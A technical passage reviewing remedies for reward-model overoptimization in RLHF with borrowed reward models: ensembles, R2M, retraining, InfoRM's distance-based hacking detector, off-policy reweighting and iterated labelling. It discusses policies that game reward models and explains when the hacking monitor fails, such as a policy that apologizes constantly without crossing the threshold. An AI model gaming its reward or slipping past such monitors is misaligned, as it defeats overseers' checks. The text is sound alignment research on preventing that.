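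The experiment followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human labellers and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. The researchers trained five reward models on the same pairs of responses, which were written by a fine-tuned starting model. In the more realistic version, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

With best-of-N and up to 12,500 samples per prompt, the ensembles improved the final gold reward over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. Using the lowest score or penalizing disagreement prevented overoptimization with both kinds of labels, but averaging the scores still led to overoptimization with noisy labels. In PPO, the first two methods reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped the remaining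 overoptimization with little loss of performance, while a single reward model needed a weight 20 times as large.

However, these five reward models differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial output layer and the order of the training data. They shared a base model and the same training data, including its gaps. If each model overrates 10% of bad answers independently, all five overrate the same answer only once in 100,000 bad answers. If half of each model's errors are common to all five, they all overrate the same bad answer at least 5% of the time, and even the lowest of their five scores is then too high.

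Later results suggest that shared errors limit the benefit of combining reward models. In Choudhury's work, several scorers for a household agent learned from different parts of the data, yet their scores all rose together while the agent got worse. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* found that averaging the scores of reward models from successive rounds of training brought no significant gain over using the newest one alone.

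Coste and colleagues trained their own ensemble, so a borrower without preference data would have to combine public reward models instead. Models from different families may make more varied errors than five copies of one model, but many were trained on overlapping data. Their scores are also on different scales, so the borrower has to convert them to a common scale first, using a sample of the policy's own answers. Otherwise, if one model's scores average 12 and another's average −4, an ensemble that uses the lowest score will nearly always use the second model's, and the first will have almost no influence. Every model must score every answer, so an ensemble of five takes roughly five times as much compute to run as a single model.

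### Giving the reward model the policy's internal state

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes R2M, one of the few remedies tested on a borrowed reward model. The paper uses Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B to train Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, neither of which is the checkpoint the reward model started from.

As a policy processes an answer, it computes a hidden state for each token, a long list of numbers that the next token's probabilities depend on. R2M passes these hidden states to the reward model through a small attention module, which condenses them into a single vector $H_{\text{policy}}$. It then mixes this vector with the reward model's own representation of the text:

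$$H = \omega H_{\text{text}} + (1-\omega)H_{\text{policy}}.$$

The reward model's output layer turns $H$ into a score. The text's weight, $\omega$, starts near 1 and falls during training to a minimum of 0.6 for the Llama policy and 0.7 for the Qwen policy, so the text always counts for more than the hidden states. Because the module processes the hidden states as a whole, it doesn't have to match the policy's tokens to the reward model's.

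After each policy update, R2M trains the reward model's attention module and output layer and keeps the rest frozen. It uses no new labels. Instead, it takes eight answers to each prompt, treats the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and trains on this pair with the standard Bradley-Terry loss. A second loss term favors scores that separate the best answers in a group more clearly from the rest.

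The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test with an AI judge, for policies trained with RLOO.

| Reward model used in training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 22.9% | 15.5% |
| Skywork's, unchanged | 28.4% | 21.9% |
| Skywork's, first trained further on UltraFeedback pairs | 30.5% | 22.8% |
| Skywork's, with only the output layer updated during training | 31.0% | 23.2% |
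| R2M without updates | 24.4% | 15.8% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 24.8% |

The hidden states seem to provide useful information. With random noise in their place, the Llama policy reached 25.4%, less than with the unchanged reward model. R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on 1,024 UltraFeedback test pairs from 72.3% to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and to 78.6% with the Llama policy.

It's less clear that R2M can correct a mismatch. The reward model supplies its own labels, so if it scores an apologetic answer highest in a group, R2M trains it to prefer that answer even more. The theoretical argument for R2M doesn't resolve this, because it compares upper limits on two reward models' errors, and the model with the smaller upper limit can still have the larger error. The dialogue runs also lasted only 100 steps (51,200 answers at 512 per step), which may be too few for slower forms of reward hacking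 to appear.

### Training a new reward model on the old data

A borrower who has the preference pairs can train their own version of the reward model from the policy's checkpoint, as Malik and colleagues advise. In the PPO experiment, this worked much better than starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Retraining also removes any differences in tokenizer and chat template.

Retraining a reward model from the policy's checkpoint doesn't remove the mismatch between the answers it learns from and the policy's own. Razin and colleagues started five reward models from that checkpoint, and the one trained only on other models' answers was the least accurate on the policy's. Retraining also depends on whether the developer has published the training data. A borrower can use Skywork's older set of 80,000 pairs, but not the 26 million pairs used to train its second series.

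### Detecting reward hacking as unusual answers

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose a reward model that can also help to detect hacking. Their reward model, InfoRM, first compresses each answer into a short random vector $s$, and a small network $g$ turns this vector into a score. For each pair, training maximizes

$$\log\sigma\big(g(s_{\text{chosen}})-g(s_{\text{rejected}})\big)-\beta\sum_{y}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(s\mid x,y)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big),$$

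where the sum covers both answers and $\mathcal N(0,I)$ is a standard normal distribution. The first term rewards correct rankings. The second charges the model for every bit of information it keeps about an answer, so it tends to discard details that don't help to predict the labels. This design is called an information bottleneck. A habit that does predict the labels in the training data, such as writing at length, could still get through, although policies trained with InfoRM wrote shorter answers than those trained with an ordinary reward model.

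To detect hacking, the researchers compute the average $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the vectors for the starting policy's answers. They then measure how unusual each later answer is by its squared Mahalanobis distance,

$$D^2 = (s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu),$$

which counts distance in standard deviations and allows for correlations between dimensions. If the starting answers roughly follow a normal distribution, a chi-squared test shows how often such a distance would arise by chance. The method flags answers with a probability below 1%, and a sharp rise in the flagged share during training is a warning sign. In tests with four language models, the answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were usually far from the starting policy's answers.

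This method is weaker when the mismatch exists from the beginning. For example, one dimension of a 100-dimensional vector might record whether an answer apologizes. An apology is about 10 standard deviations from the average for policy A, which apologizes 1% of the time, but only 3 for policy B, which apologizes 10% of the time. The other 99 dimensions of an ordinary answer add about 99 to $D^2$, and the threshold is about 136. An answer that apologizes therefore has a $D^2$ of about 198 for A, which is easy to detect, but only about 108 for B. Policy B could come to apologize in nearly every answer without exceeding the threshold.

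A borrower also cannot just add the test to a downloaded reward model, because Miao and colleagues found that answers that looked unusual in an ordinary reward model's internal representation did not reliably indicate hacking. A borrower with some preference data could train a reward model with a bottleneck as a separate monitor. The researchers used InfoRM to monitor policies trained with ordinary reward models, but those reward models had learned from the same preference data as InfoRM.

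The distance can also serve as a penalty in training. Miao and colleagues subtracted a multiple of $D$ from each reward, which limits unusual answers without holding every token close to the starting policy's probabilities. On helpfulness prompts, a Llama 2 policy trained with InfoRM won 58.5% of comparisons against one trained with an ordinary reward model and lost 13.9%. InfoRM's benefit was less consistent on harmlessness prompts. A Qwen2.5 policy trained with InfoRM won 29.7% of comparisons and lost 37.8% against one trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. With the distance penalty added to InfoRM training, the policy won 33.9% and lost 27.1%.

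### Reweighting old preference pairs

Old pairs are more useful if training gives extra weight to the answers the current policy is likely to write. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* multiplies each pair's Bradley-Terry loss by

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)\;\pi_{\text{now}}(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)},$$

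where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the answers and $\pi_{\text{now}}$ is the one in training. With unlimited data, the weighted loss equals the loss on fresh pairs from the current policy, so the method needs no new answers or labels. It works in rounds:

1. Train a reward model on the original pairs.
2. Train the policy against it, for 100,000 samples in the main experiments.
3. Compute new weights and retrain the reward model on the same pairs.
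4. Reset PPO's value network and optimizer, and measure the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the original one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

In a summarization task, an AI judge compared the policy's summaries with reference summaries. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy won 62.9% of comparisons after ordinary PPO and 73.6% after three rounds of this method, averaged over three seeds. A 6.9-billion-parameter policy trained with GRPO improved from 64.9% to 79.8%. The gains on short chat questions were only about 3 points.

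The weights may explain only a small part of the full method's gain. Keeping the original reward model and changing only the reference point of the KL penalty raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, which is 7.9 of the 12.1 points that the full method gained in that test. The comparison used one seed, and the remaining 4.2 points are not much larger than the variation between seeds.

The weights in these experiments were also almost equal. If both answers are 100 tokens long and the current policy gives every token a 10% higher probability than the old one did, then $w = 1.1^{200}$, or about 190 million. A few pairs like this would dominate the loss. To prevent this, the researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns 190 million into about 1.02. This makes training stable but removes most of the correction.

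This difficulty is worse for a borrower, because the two policies may differ greatly from the start. Real policies differ in thousands of ways at once, but even if A and B differed only in how often they apologize, the full correction would make A's pairs about as useful as 30% as many pairs written by B.

The method also needs $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the probabilities that the original policies gave to their own answers. Public preference data seldom include these. A borrower can recompute them if a known open model wrote the answers, but not if the answers came from GPT-4 or from models that the developer hasn't named. A cruder option is to weight pairs by the current policy's probabilities alone. In the same study, DPO weighted this way did better than ordinary DPO on summaries with the smallest policy (47.0% against 43.7%), but slightly worse in both chat tests.

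### Labelling the policy's own answers

If the borrower can pay for labels, the most direct remedy is to label the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model between rounds of policy training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested how best to do this with a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy and small reward models. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs. The researchers ran most settings with eight random seeds.

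| Choice in each round | Options compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Newest pairs; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all pairs | All pairs did best |
| Reward model | Newest; mean or lowest score across rounds; averaged weights | Little difference with 70 million parameters; taking the mean or lowest score worked better with 160 million |
| Policy's starting point | Original SFT policy; latest policy; a blend of policies | The original SFT policy was the most reliable |

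After the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, every method of combining the data kept the gold reward positive, as long as the policy restarted from the SFT checkpoint. Most of the improvement came within three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four.

Restarting the policy avoids having to repair one that has already learned to exploit a reward model. Policies that continued from the latest checkpoint often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. Training the reward models on all the pairs takes more compute. Over four rounds, they train on 10,000 pairs in total instead of 4,000, although the number of new labels is the same.

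A borrower should probably collect the first batch of labels before any reinforcement learning, because the reward model may already misjudge the original policy's answers. The study doesn't show how to combine those labels with a borrowed reward model, because all its reward models were trained from the same base checkpoint. If 1,000 new pairs were added to 80,000 public ones, the new pairs would be only about 1% of the data, perhaps too few to have much effect unless training gave them extra weight. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, the policy's own answers had to make up half the data to raise the reward model's accuracy on such answers by about 5 points.

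### Comparing costs and evidence

| Remedy | What the borrower needs | Main extra cost | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger KL penalty | Finished reward model | Less improvement | Drift from the policy's own early answers |
| Length penalty | Finished reward model | Possible new biases | Borrowed reward models |
| Ensemble | Several reward models, or data to train them | Scoring every answer several times | Drift |
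| R2M | Finished reward model and the policy's hidden states | Small updates at every step | Borrowed reward model |
| Retraining from the policy's checkpoint | Preference pairs | One reward-model training run | Direct comparison with mismatched reward models |
| InfoRM | Preference pairs | Training a special reward model | Drift |
| Off-policy correction | Preference pairs and the original policies' probabilities | 19% more computing time | Drift |
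| Iterated training | New labels in every round | Labelling and repeated training | Drift |

The 19% comes from a run on eight GPUs, where training with the off-policy correction took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for ordinary PPO. Each retraining of the 1-billion-parameter reward model took 42 minutes, plus 10 to compute the weights. Generating the policy's answers took most of the time, so retraining a reward model of similar size takes little time compared with the rest of RLHF. Human labels can easily cost more than the computing.

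Methods that passed only a drift test may still help a borrower, since a borrowed reward model also becomes less reliable as the policy changes. R2M has worked with a borrowed reward model, but nobody appears to have compared it with collecting even a small set of new labels on the same policy, so whether it is the best choice is unknown. Labels on the policy's own answers can reveal errors that the reward model makes with high confidence. A borrower with a limited budget can use the accuracy check from before training to decide whether a full round of labels is worth paying for.
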